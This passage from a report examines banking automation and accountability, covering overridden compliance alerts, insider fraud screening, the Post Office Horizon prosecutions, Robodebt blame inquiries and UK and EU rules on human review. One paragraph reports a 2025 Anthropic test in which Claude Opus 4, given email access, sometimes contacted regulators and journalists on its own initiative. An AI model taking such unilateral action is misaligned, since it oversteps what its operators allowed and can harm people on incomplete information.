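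The main objection to the idea that automation removes corruption is that software moves discretion from the clerk at the counter to whoever sets the thresholds, grants the exemptions and decides which data the system receives. A criminal has fewer of these people to approach, but each of them can do far more. A bribed teller can help the customers who come to one branch, while an executive who removes a rule helps every customer it would have caught. The executive's decision also looks like ordinary management. Gift cards given to a teller are evidence of a crime, but a flat budget can be presented as an achievement, as two TD executives did in their annual self-assessments.

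### Alerts that managers set aside

Managers can also overrule the software's findings without changing the software. In May 2019 The New York Times reported that software at Deutsche Bank had raised alerts in 2016 and 2017 about transactions by entities that Donald Trump and his son-in-law Jared Kushner controlled. Five current and former employees said that compliance staff reviewed the alerts and prepared suspicious activity reports, but that executives decided not to file them (*Deutsche Bank staff saw suspicious activity in Trump and Kushner accounts*, carried by the Star-Advertiser). Former employees said that executives had a pattern of rejecting valid reports to protect relationships with lucrative clients.

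Deutsche Bank denied the allegation, saying that it had never prevented an investigator from escalating suspicious activity and that legal restrictions stopped it from correcting the story in detail, according to DW's *Deutsche Bank denies Trump laundering report* (2019). Both versions could be partly true. Property developers often make large payments that set off alerts for innocent reasons. An outsider cannot tell a sound decision not to report from a corrupt one, because the secrecy that keeps customers from learning about reports also hides the reasons for not making them.

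More is known about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier whom US prosecutors charged with sex trafficking in 2019, because lawsuits made some of the records public. JPMorgan kept him as a client until 2013. Mediaite's *JPMorgan Brass Ignored Red Flags for Years* summarises a New York Times Magazine investigation for which reporters reviewed more than 13,000 pages of bank records, testimony and financial data. They found that executives had overridden warnings from compliance officers and senior lawyers for years, while Epstein moved more than $1 billion through the bank.

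Democratic staff on the US Senate Finance Committee reached a similar conclusion in a November 2025 memo, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. underreported Epstein’s suspicious transactions to the U.S. government* (2025). They found evidence in newly unsealed records that the bank had reported too few of Epstein's suspicious transactions for nearly two decades, and they called for an investigation into whether this was deliberate. A longer report in August 2026 also covered Deutsche Bank and Bank of America. According to OPB's *Senate Democrats say banks turned blind eye to suspicious moves* (2026), more than a dozen bankers at the three banks knew of suspicious transactions, some as early as 2002, but the banks mostly did not report them until after Epstein's arrest in 2019.

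JPMorgan Chase (2025) told the committee that it deeply regretted having had Epstein as a client and would not have kept him if it had believed he was committing crimes. The bank added that its executives, except Jes Staley, had acted with integrity. Senator Ron Wyden, who led the inquiry, answered that one employee could not be responsible for a failure on that scale. One party's staff wrote the reports without the banks' cooperation, but the bank's own records are harder to dismiss.

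In both cases an employee or a program had noticed something, and someone more senior could stop it from going further. Automation could remove that power only if the software sent its alerts straight to the authorities. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, this would mean reporting 19,980 innocent people along with 950 launderers. A person therefore has to filter the alerts, but that person need not be someone who gains from keeping the client. A bank has most reason to overrule its staff when the customer is valuable. An ordinary customer like James, who lost his account in New Zealand after a dispute over NZ$50, has no executive who wants to keep him.

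### Using software to find dishonest employees

Banks can also screen their own staff. One method compares each employee with colleagues in similar jobs. If *x* is the number of blocks an employee lifted in a month, *μ* the average for comparable employees and *σ* the standard deviation, which measures how much they normally vary, the system calculates

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

and flags anyone with a high score. If colleagues lift six blocks a month on average with a standard deviation of three, someone who lifts 24 has a score of 6. She may be taking bribes, or she may be the person her branch asks to deal with customers who have locked themselves out.

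Access logs record which customer files each employee opened and when. The system can then look for files that an employee had no business reason to open, which might have exposed Low. Link analysis connects employees with accounts through shared addresses, telephone numbers and payments. TD's records contained several such links. One employee opened dozens of accounts for foreign citizens at a single address in Miami, and some employees received bribes in their own TD accounts, in a few cases directly from accounts they had opened.

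Separation of duties prevents misconduct instead of detecting it, by dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, a bank can stop the employee who opened an account from lifting a block on it. *Banks Tighten Controls After Insider Fraud and Laundering Guilty Pleas* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises advice from the law firm Bradley Arant, which recommends higher-level approval when an employee opens an account without the customer present, a later review of such cases, and a flag when one person issues an unusual number of cards.

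There is very little independent evidence of how accurate these methods are. The law firm gives sensible advice but no test results. *New statistical approach proposed to tackle internal fraud*, an article on Risk.net, describes a technique that compares several samples, instead of searching one large set for odd patterns, to spot data that dishonest employees have made up. It is a proposal, so it does not establish how well the technique would work in a bank. The TD cases are also weak evidence because, although they prove that the signs were there, investigators found them after an arrest, when they knew where to look, and nobody has counted how many honest employees would have shown the same signs.

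Corrupt employees, like criminal customers, are rare, so a system that screens for them can flag mostly honest people. Suppose a bank has 20,000 employees, of whom 20 take bribes, and its system catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 16 corrupt employees and about 200 honest ones. Only about 7% of those flagged would be corrupt, which is enough to justify an inquiry but not a dismissal.

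TD could have looked for corrupt employees without a better algorithm. In 2019 an internal team analysed the flow of money to Colombia, identified the branches where it was concentrated and recommended that the bank investigate possible "inside jobs". The heads of the compliance department received the analysis, but over the next 18 months the bank adopted none of the team's recommendations. Managers abandoned changes to branch procedures because of the staff they would require and the possible effect on customers. TD identified its corrupt employees only after the police arrested one of them in October 2023.

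China's Zero Trust system points to the same weakness. The South China Morning Post reported in February 2019 that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies had developed the system to find corrupt officials. It compared data from more than 150 government databases, including records of property and family relationships, to find signs such as an unexplained increase in an official's wealth. The newspaper reported that since 2012 it had helped catch 8,721 officials, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. But it covered only about 30 counties and cities, and several had already switched it off. Researchers on the project said that some officials were uncomfortable with the technology, and that it could not explain its conclusions, so a person had to check each case. Nobody can calculate the system's precision without knowing how many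 honest officials it flagged. Local governments had a good reason to drop a tool that might accuse people unfairly, but the people who decided to drop it were among those it monitored.

AI agents raise the same problem, since an agent that investigates customers may come across fraud by its own employer. In 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in invented situations, including one in which a drug company falsified trial data. Given access to email and told to act boldly, the model sometimes reported the company to regulators and journalists on its own initiative. Anthropic warned that such action could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. The model's behavior also depended on its instructions. In a bank, managers would write these, and an executive who wanted to hide something could tell the agent to leave such matters to management.

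### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office case in the UK began as a search for dishonest insiders. The Post Office is a state-owned company, and self-employed managers called sub-postmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, which recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office treated the sub-postmaster as liable for it.

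Faults in Horizon could create shortfalls when no money was missing. Sub-postmasters who called the helpline were often told to make up the difference, and many did so from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong because they could not open the branch the next day without balancing the books. The Post Office dismissed many of them and prosecuted hundreds for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these cases, acting as the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

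Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions for correcting a shortfall, and the shortfall doubled. The Post Office later charged her with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the theft charge, and she repaid the money. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly called the helpline about unexplained losses. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and in 2007 a judge rejected his argument that the computer was at fault. The court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, and he went bankrupt.

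The law made it very hard for sub-postmasters to argue successfully that the computer was wrong. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, because the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered it impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault, but the records that could show one belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

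The presumption is reasonable for a machine that fails much less often than people steal. Suppose one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals, and Horizon wrongly shows a shortfall at five branches in 1,000. About five of every six shortfalls would then be false, even though the system would be right about more than 99% of branches. These figures are invented, but the Post Office should have asked for the real ones when hundreds of people with no criminal record suddenly appeared to be thieves.

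People reviewed the cases at every stage. Auditors visited the branches, investigators interviewed the sub-postmasters, lawyers approved the charges, and judges and juries heard some of the cases. Most of them assumed Horizon was right, an automation bias that spread through a whole institution. As with Michigan's averaged wages, adding another reviewer who accepted the same premise gave little protection.

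In 2012 the Post Office hired outside forensic accountants, Second Sight, who reported in 2013 that Horizon had contained defects. That July a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence, but it did not tell all the people it had already convicted, and in 2015 it ended Second Sight's work.

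The former sub-postmaster Alan Bates led 555 claimants in a High Court case against the Post Office. In December 2019 the judge found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change the data in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's. Three years later Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

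The government set up a public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, covered the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and left blame to a later volume. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. It also found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the company maintained throughout that the system's data was always accurate.

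Reform of the presumption has been slower than the quashing of the convictions. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how courts should treat evidence produced by software. It had to consider which evidence a stricter rule should cover, because a rule strict enough to catch a system like Horizon could also require experts to vouch for every text message and speed camera. To limit this burden, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists had earlier suggested that the party relying on the software should first disclose the software's known faults, security record and history of changes, and should have to prove its reliability only if these gave reason for doubt.

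### Controls that protect both the institution and the accused

TD's employees let guilty people through, and the Post Office convicted innocent ones. Some controls would have made both harder.

One safeguard is to require two people to approve the most sensitive decisions. In the earlier example, a criminal who could choose among 20 employees had an 18% chance of finding one who would take a bribe. The chance of finding two would be about 1.7%. If the system chose the second person at random, that person would also be corrupt about one time in 100. Having two people review every alert would be expensive, so the rule is best suited to decisions where one person can do the most harm: lifting a freeze, exempting a customer, switching off a monitoring rule, or accusing an employee of theft. This rule would have stopped Ayala from unblocking a card by himself and one Post Office investigator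 from deciding that a shortfall meant dishonesty.

The two people must actually be independent. Two tellers who both receive gift cards from Sze give a bank no protection, and two executives with the same budget target will probably agree to drop an expensive rule.

Banks also need logs that staff cannot alter, covering decisions about individual customers and changes to thresholds and exemptions. Such a log would name the employee who lifted a block and the executive who removed a rule, with the reason each gave. It would also protect honest people, though it would do little for them if only their accuser could read it. A complete record of Fujitsu's changes to branch accounts, open to the sub-postmasters and their lawyers, could have given them the evidence the courts expected from them. The law may not allow bank customers to see reports about themselves, so an ombudsman or regulator would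 have to read the log on their behalf.

Investigators should not depend on the people they investigate, or gain from the result. A compliance officer who needs an executive's permission to report that executive's client is in a weak position, and so is a sub-postmaster whose accuser also runs the prosecution. Independence achieves little without power, however. TD's internal auditors told the bank in 2020 that it had no proper process for creating new monitoring rules, a problem its regulator had raised seven years earlier. The finding was still unresolved at the next year's audit. Second Sight was also independent, but the Post Office ended its work. Investigators need to be able to take their findings to someone who can compel managers to act, and managers must not be able to end the investigation themselves.

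## Who answers when nobody reviewed the outcome?

When software wrongly closes a customer's account, even an investigator with power over managers may struggle to say who was responsible. If no employee reviewed the case, the bank cannot name the person who made the mistake, and several firms may have contributed to it. Whether anyone is accountable to the customer depends on what "accountable" means.

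### Three meanings of accountability

Being accountable can mean having to explain what happened, having to compensate the people harmed, or facing blame and punishment. Each can exist without the others. An insurer pays for a burst pipe that was nobody's fault, a speeding driver pays a fine even if nobody was hurt, and a public inquiry can explain a disaster without being able to punish anyone.

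When nobody reviewed the decision to close an account, blame is harder to justify than an explanation or compensation. The bank can explain the closure if it has a record of how it happened, and it needs only money and a rule about who pays to compensate the customer. To blame someone fairly, an investigator usually has to show that the person could have known about the danger and could have acted differently.

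### One wrongly closed account

Suppose a caterer in Leeds receives £8,000 for a wedding. Her bank licenses its monitoring software from a vendor, and the software also uses a risk score from a separate data company. The data company has merged her record with that of a namesake who once let fraudsters use an account. Her combined score exceeds the threshold that a senior manager approved, and the software closes her account overnight. No employee looks at the case. She cannot pay her suppliers and loses a £1,500 booking.

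The bank has the greatest responsibility to her because it has a contract with her and cannot transfer its duties to a supplier. It may have to give reasons for the closure, unless an exception for suspected crime applies. If she complains, the Financial Ombudsman Service can order the bank to compensate her for the lost booking if it finds that the bank treated her unfairly, without identifying an employee at fault. The FCA can also fine the bank, but usually for weak systems rather than one wrong closure, and the money goes to the Treasury.

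The vendor has no contract with the caterer. Its contract with the bank may require it to explain the model or share the bank's losses. Under UK data protection law, a firm that handles personal data on a client's instructions is liable to the person concerned only if it breaks its own duties or goes beyond those instructions. The vendor would probably not be liable just for building a model that relies too much on an outside score.

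The FCA also has little direct power over most vendors. Financial firms told their trade body they wanted clarity on how the rules apply when unregulated technology providers are involved, according to TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. The Mills Review, the FCA's July 2026 study of that subject, recommended that the regulator seek wider powers over such providers in the long term, according to the law firm CMS's *The Mills Review*. Wider powers would help the FCA supervise vendors but not, by themselves, give the caterer a claim against one.

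The data company holds information about her in its own right, so it owes her more than the vendor does. She can demand a copy of her record and have the mistake corrected. If the company broke data protection law by merging two people's records, she can also claim compensation, and the ICO could fine the company. But first she has to find out that the company exists. The company might face more legal risk in the European Union. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself count as the decision when a lender relies on it heavily.

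The senior manager who approved the threshold owes the caterer nothing directly. He answers to the regulators, who can fine him or ban him from the industry. The FCA does not settle individual complaints, though it can make a bank compensate a group of customers. It answers to Parliament for its own conduct, and the law protects it from most claims for damages.

| | Explanation | Compensation | Blame or punishment |
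|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Gives reasons, with exceptions for suspected crime | Pays if the ombudsman or a court finds against it | FCA can fine it |
| Vendor | Explains the model to the bank, if their contract says so | Usually pays the bank, if anyone | May lose the contract |
| Data company | Gives the customer her record on request | Pays if it broke data protection law | ICO can fine it |
| Senior manager | Explains his decisions to regulators | Owes her nothing | Regulators can fine or ban him |
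| FCA | Explains itself to Parliament | Rarely pays, but can make the bank pay | Criticism from MPs |

The caterer can therefore get money without anybody working out who was at fault. A full explanation is harder to get, because no single firm has all of it. The bank can see that her score was high but not why, and the data company cannot see what the bank did with the score. The bank could fix much of this when it buys the software and the score, by requiring both suppliers to explain any individual result within a few days.

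### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what learning machines do. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for its behaviour only if that person knows how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so its maker cannot predict the new rules and its operator cannot follow them closely enough to step in. Blaming either would therefore be unjust. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms that the traditional idea of responsibility does not cover.

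The argument explains only part of the caterer's case. Perhaps nobody could have predicted this customer's score. But someone at the data company chose to match people by name without checking dates of birth, someone at the bank bought the score without asking how often it mixed people up, and the senior manager let the software close accounts without any check. All of them could have foreseen that some innocent customers would suffer, even if not which ones. Someone who releases an unpredictable system deserves blame if releasing it was careless.

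The caterer's difficulty is closer to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none seems responsible. The problem can arise without machine learning. Michigan and Australia used simple division to spread people's wages evenly, and any official who worked through one example could have seen what would go wrong.

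Matthias's argument is stronger when everyone has been careful. If the bank tests its software thoroughly, keeps wrong closures rare and corrects them quickly, and the caterer still loses her booking, it may be true that nobody did anything wrong. The argument is also stronger when software changes so often that last month's tests are a poor guide to this month's behaviour. Even if nobody is to blame, the customer could still be compensated. English law makes the keeper of a dangerous species of animal pay for the injuries it causes, even without proof of carelessness, and Parliament could apply the same rule to automated account closures.

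### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued that when a system fails, the blame can wrongly fall on a human operator who had little control over it. The operator then protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the control room staff, although an indicator light had led the staff to think an open valve was closed. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

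In finance, for example, the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over shortfalls that came from an accounting system they could not inspect.

No employee saw the caterer's case, so at first nobody is close enough to take the blame. Suppose that after she complains, the bank makes an analyst approve every closure in a minute or two. The analyst sees a high score from an outside company but cannot see that company's records. When the next innocent customer goes to a newspaper, the bank can truthfully say that an analyst approved the closure, and it may discipline the analyst for the data company's mistake. In *It's still not magic*, a 2026 report for a British banking charity, Keyur Patel writes that human intervention works only if people have the time, expertise, authority and confidence to challenge the system. An analyst who lacks these can be blamed for a closure but can do little to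 protect the customer.

The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone can occur in the same institution. Managers who have divided a decision among so many people that none of them seems responsible may be tempted to blame the employee nearest to the outcome. A fairer rule is to blame people in proportion to what they could have changed. By that rule, the senior manager, who could have required a telephone call before every closure, deserves more blame than the analyst, who with luck could have changed one.

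### Who was punished for Robodebt

Australia made an unusual effort to find out which officials were to blame for Robodebt, the scheme that billed benefit claimants for debts based on averaged income. The Royal Commission referred serving officials to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees conduct in the federal public service, and department heads and a minister referred others. *Part A* of the Australian Public Service Commission's report on the inquiries gives the total as 16.

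In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 of the 16 had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times between them. Eight of the 12 had already left, so the commission could not sanction them. They have to disclose the finding only if a public service employer asks about it in the next five years. Independent advisers recommended penalties for the four who still worked there, including reprimands, fines and demotions. The commission's *Executive summary* states that all four received sanctions, but according to the commissioner's statement, one retired before the sanction could take effect.

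The most senior people among the 12 were Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each run the Department of Human Services. Parliament amended the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former heads of agencies. Reviewers found that Campbell had broken the code 12 times and Leon 13 times. Campbell's breaches included causing averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or should have known, that the resulting debts might be wrong. The reviewers did not uphold an allegation that she had misled Cabinet. Leon's breaches included telling the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position on averaging was "not uncertain".

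A separate body, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), investigated six people for corruption and announced in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (NACC, 2026), Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either to prosecutors, because key statements from its investigation were inadmissible in criminal courts and the remaining evidence was too weak. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who initiated the scheme and later became prime minister. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the NACC found that he failed to realise the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments.

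The investigators blamed officials for misleading one another, not seeking legal advice and ignoring warnings, but not for any individual false debt. Unlike in Elish's cases, responsibility did not fall on the employees nearest to the claimants. The commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, noted that front-line staff had raised concerns and nobody had listened. The investigators looked for blame at the right level, but the people they found there mostly avoided penalties, and the settlements with claimants came from public funds.

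De Brouwer also wrote that "but I wasn't told" was not a good enough excuse. He accepted that a department head does not have to "know and micro-manage everything", but said the head must give staff the time and information to do their jobs and have the right assurance that they are doing them.

### The UK's senior managers regime

British financial regulation assigns this kind of responsibility to named people before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In response, Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement lists the parts of the business that manager is responsible for. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills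 Review into AI* (2026) describes the regime as a possible safeguard against firms pursuing growth through AI without adequate oversight.

When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can hold a senior manager responsible only if it shows that the breach took place in that manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps it could reasonably expect of someone in that position. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manager can fail in this way by allowing a breach to continue as well as by not preventing it.

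Regulators judge whether a manager's steps were reasonable in the circumstances at the time. They consider what he knew or should have known, whether he delegated to competent people and checked their work, and how he reacted to warnings. In the caterer's case, reasonable steps would probably include asking the data company how often it merged two people, testing the software on past customers, and tracking how many closures the bank later reversed. At Starling, a monthly count of sanctions alerts would have shown that something was wrong.

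The case of Carlos Abarca suggests how regulators may treat a manager who relies on a supplier. Abarca was chief information officer of the British bank TSB when it moved to a new computer system in 2018 and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised the system's supplier, and had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. By the same reasoning, the caterer's bank could not rely on its vendor's word that the software worked.

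No senior manager has a role devoted to AI, and the Mills Review did not recommend creating one, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The regulators think the existing roles already cover AI, according to DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus*. Responsibility for the caterer's closure could fall to the executive in charge of operations and technology, the chief risk officer, or the officer responsible for preventing money laundering. If each assumes another is checking the software, the regime recreates the problem of many hands it was supposed to solve.

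David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI. But no enforcement case has yet shown how much oversight of AI is enough, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. The FCA has asked what would count as reasonable steps when a model updates weekly and includes components the firm does not control. The committee was concerned that senior managers would struggle to prove they understood and controlled models nobody can explain, according to the law firm RPC's *AI in financial services*.

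In January 2026 the committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on individual accountability by the end of the year (Linklaters, *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*). In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples are meant to help firms apply the existing rules (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). David Rundle said in a comment article, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), that they did little to clarify what regulators expect.

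### From checking each output to answering for the whole process

In 2023, firms told the Bank of England and the FCA that their existing governance and the senior managers regime were sufficient for the risks of AI (*FS2/23*). By late 2025, some of them doubted the usual safeguard of keeping a human in the loop. According to the Bank's summary of three roundtables with UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers, participants thought that the rise of AI agents challenged this idea, and that tracing how inputs lead to outputs was no longer workable for complex models. Several wanted risk managers to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. The firms had a financial interest in this conclusion because reviewers are expensive.

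The AI Consortium, in which experts from banks, technology companies and universities advise the Bank of England and the FCA, had a similar debate. In February, one member said that errors may become hard to detect, and that firms may have to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). According to the June minutes, members observed that a human in the loop is a common safeguard but not always a practical one, and suggested simulations that show how a system responds to unexpected data. One of the consortium's workshops still included a human in the loop among the features that can make a system explainable. The minutes record members' opinions, not policy.

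In a speech at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks might be needed (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Seers, reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient. Breeden was discussing agents that trade in financial markets or shop for customers, where a person could hardly approve every step, whereas a bank has more time to review a decision to close an account.

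The most direct criticism came from officials at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally. They warned that having people oversee individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They said institutions must instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have before adopting the technology. The FSB had also published a report in June that "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards for AI agents, which firms already use to detect fraud, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

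This approach would help the caterer by making the bank responsible for the whole process. If the bank were responsible only for checking outputs, it could defend itself by showing that an analyst approved the closure, even though the analyst could not have seen the mistake. Under this approach, it would also have to show that it checked the data company's records, where the mistake was made.

None of these statements gives banks permission to close accounts without review. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the Mills Review calls for firms to keep meaningful human control over fraud and financial crime decisions that affect fairness, accountability or harm to customers. The review found the senior managers regime robust where a person operates the AI, works alongside it or remains available for it to consult. It raised more concern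 about systems that act with greater autonomy, because it is harder for people to see how those systems work.

### Can a manager answer for errors he cannot see?

Critics can object that a named manager is then accountable only on paper. City AM's *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* notes that the manager remains legally responsible, but that it is unclear how anyone can fulfil that responsibility when AI works too fast for humans to oversee. The manager at the caterer's bank never hears of her. He can show the FCA a policy, a committee's approval and a certificate from the vendor, but a bank that wrongly closes thousands of accounts might have all three. Punishing him for the closure of her account would seem arbitrary, and if regulators accept the documents as evidence that he took reasonable steps, his responsibility has no effect on what happens to customers.

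Supporters of process accountability reply that the manager does not need to see every case, because tests can tell him how often the software is wrong. Suppose the bank's software closes 4,000 accounts a month. Investigators pick 400 of them at random, telephone the customers and examine their documents. At half an hour each this takes 200 hours, compared with 2,000 hours to review them all. If they find that 120 closures, or 30%, were wrong, the usual margin of error is

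1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points. The manager now knows that the software wrongly closes somewhere between about 1,020 and 1,380 accounts a month. If he does nothing, the FCA has good evidence that he did not take reasonable steps.

However, investigators have to find out the truth about each customer. If they looked only at the data company's score, they would count the caterer's closure as correct. Rare causes are also easy to miss. If one closure in every 100 is wrong because of merged records, the sample would contain about four such closures, which might look like unrelated accidents unless investigators recorded the cause of each mistake.

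A manager may also prefer not to test. TD Bank's executives almost never tested their monitoring thresholds, and nobody can confront a manager with an error rate the bank never measured. The reply therefore works only if regulators treat a lack of testing as a failure in itself. According to Skadden, the Mills Review moves in this direction by recommending that firms prove their outcomes through continuous monitoring rather than a single validation.

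Even good tests help the regulator more than they help most customers. The bank can reopen the 120 accounts its investigators found, but about 1,080 other innocent customers would still be without theirs. Unless the caterer was in the sample, she would need someone at the bank who could trace the merged record, tell her about it and reopen her account.

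## Where does the law require a human to review the decision?

The caterer in Leeds needs someone at the bank to review her case. Whether she can insist on this depends on where she lives and the kind of decision. Some laws require a person to review the decision before it takes effect, while others let the customer ask for a human review afterwards.

It matters a great deal whether review happens before or after an account is closed. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, a careful reviewer who sees every case before closure saves the accounts of about 18,000 wrongly flagged people. If the bank instead closes every flagged account and reviews only on request, and one customer in 20 asks, the same reviewer restores about 900 accounts, and review takes about 520 hours instead of more than 10,000. Even one in 20 may be too high, since fewer than one in 100 UK customers who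 lost an account over financial crime can have complained to the ombudsman.

### The EU's general rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court treated this right as a ban, so a firm may not make such a decision unless an exception applies, even if the customer never objects.

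There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The firm normally has a month to respond to such a request.

When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only that the law contain suitable safeguards, which need not include a human reviewer. The preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as one purpose such a law may serve. German tax law, for example, has let tax offices issue assessments entirely by computer since 2017. It also requires officials to examine the cases the risk software flags, along with a random sample of the others.

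If the caterer's bank were in Lyon, somebody would have to consider her case before her account was closed, unless a French or EU law authorised the automated closure. She has not consented to automated closures, and the bank would struggle to argue that one was necessary for its contract with her. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, automation is not "necessary" if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Article 22 therefore requires review in advance by default, and only on request where the contract or consent exception applies.

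Article 22 of the GDPR sets stricter limits for sensitive data, such as information about religion or health. Software may not base a significant decision on such data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. But the GDPR protects individuals, so an association cannot invoke Article 22 when a bank closes its account. Koffi Agodjro's mosque in France would probably have had no claim under the article.

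The GDPR also requires firms to give people meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after its software had refused credit card applications from people with good credit records. According to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025), the commissioner fined the company because it had not properly explained the refusals when the applicants asked. That failure is easier to prove than an unlawful use of automation.

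### Money-laundering checks from July 2027

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027, has a more specific rule for banks and other firms that must check their customers. Article 76(5), which Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) reproduces, lets these firms make decisions with automated processes or AI if they meet three conditions.

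One condition is that the system use only data the firm obtained through its customer checks. A bank that used a purchased risk score, as the caterer's bank did, would have to show that it obtained the score as part of those checks.

Another condition is that certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". These decisions include accepting, refusing or keeping a customer, carrying out or refusing a one-off transaction for someone who is not a regular customer, and increasing or reducing the checks on a customer. The firm may adopt the decision only if it meets this condition, so the natural reading is that a person must act before the decision takes effect, although the article does not contain the word "before".

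The rule covers favourable decisions as well as harmful ones. The Hong Kong bank whose engine passes or rejects business applicants in real time, and sends only the doubtful ones to staff, would break the rule in the EU with both its automatic approvals and its automatic rejections. Many European banks also open accounts in minutes with no employee involved, and they will have to add a person or argue that some lighter form of involvement is meaningful. A reviewer who must approve thousands of honest applicants a day has less time for the few the software marks for rejection, so covering favourable decisions could weaken the rule's protection for people like the caterer.

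The last condition gives the customer a right to an explanation and a right to challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. The exception does not remove the requirement for human intervention. But it could leave many customers without an explanation, because banks often close an account soon after reporting its owner, and staff may feel unable to explain the closure without hinting at the report. The scope of the exception may be the first thing customers and banks dispute.

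The article protects "the customer", a term that covers companies and associations, so Agodjro's mosque would benefit from it. It would also have let Atilio Andrade ask why his bank had closed his account, and perhaps discover that his business had been mislabeled.

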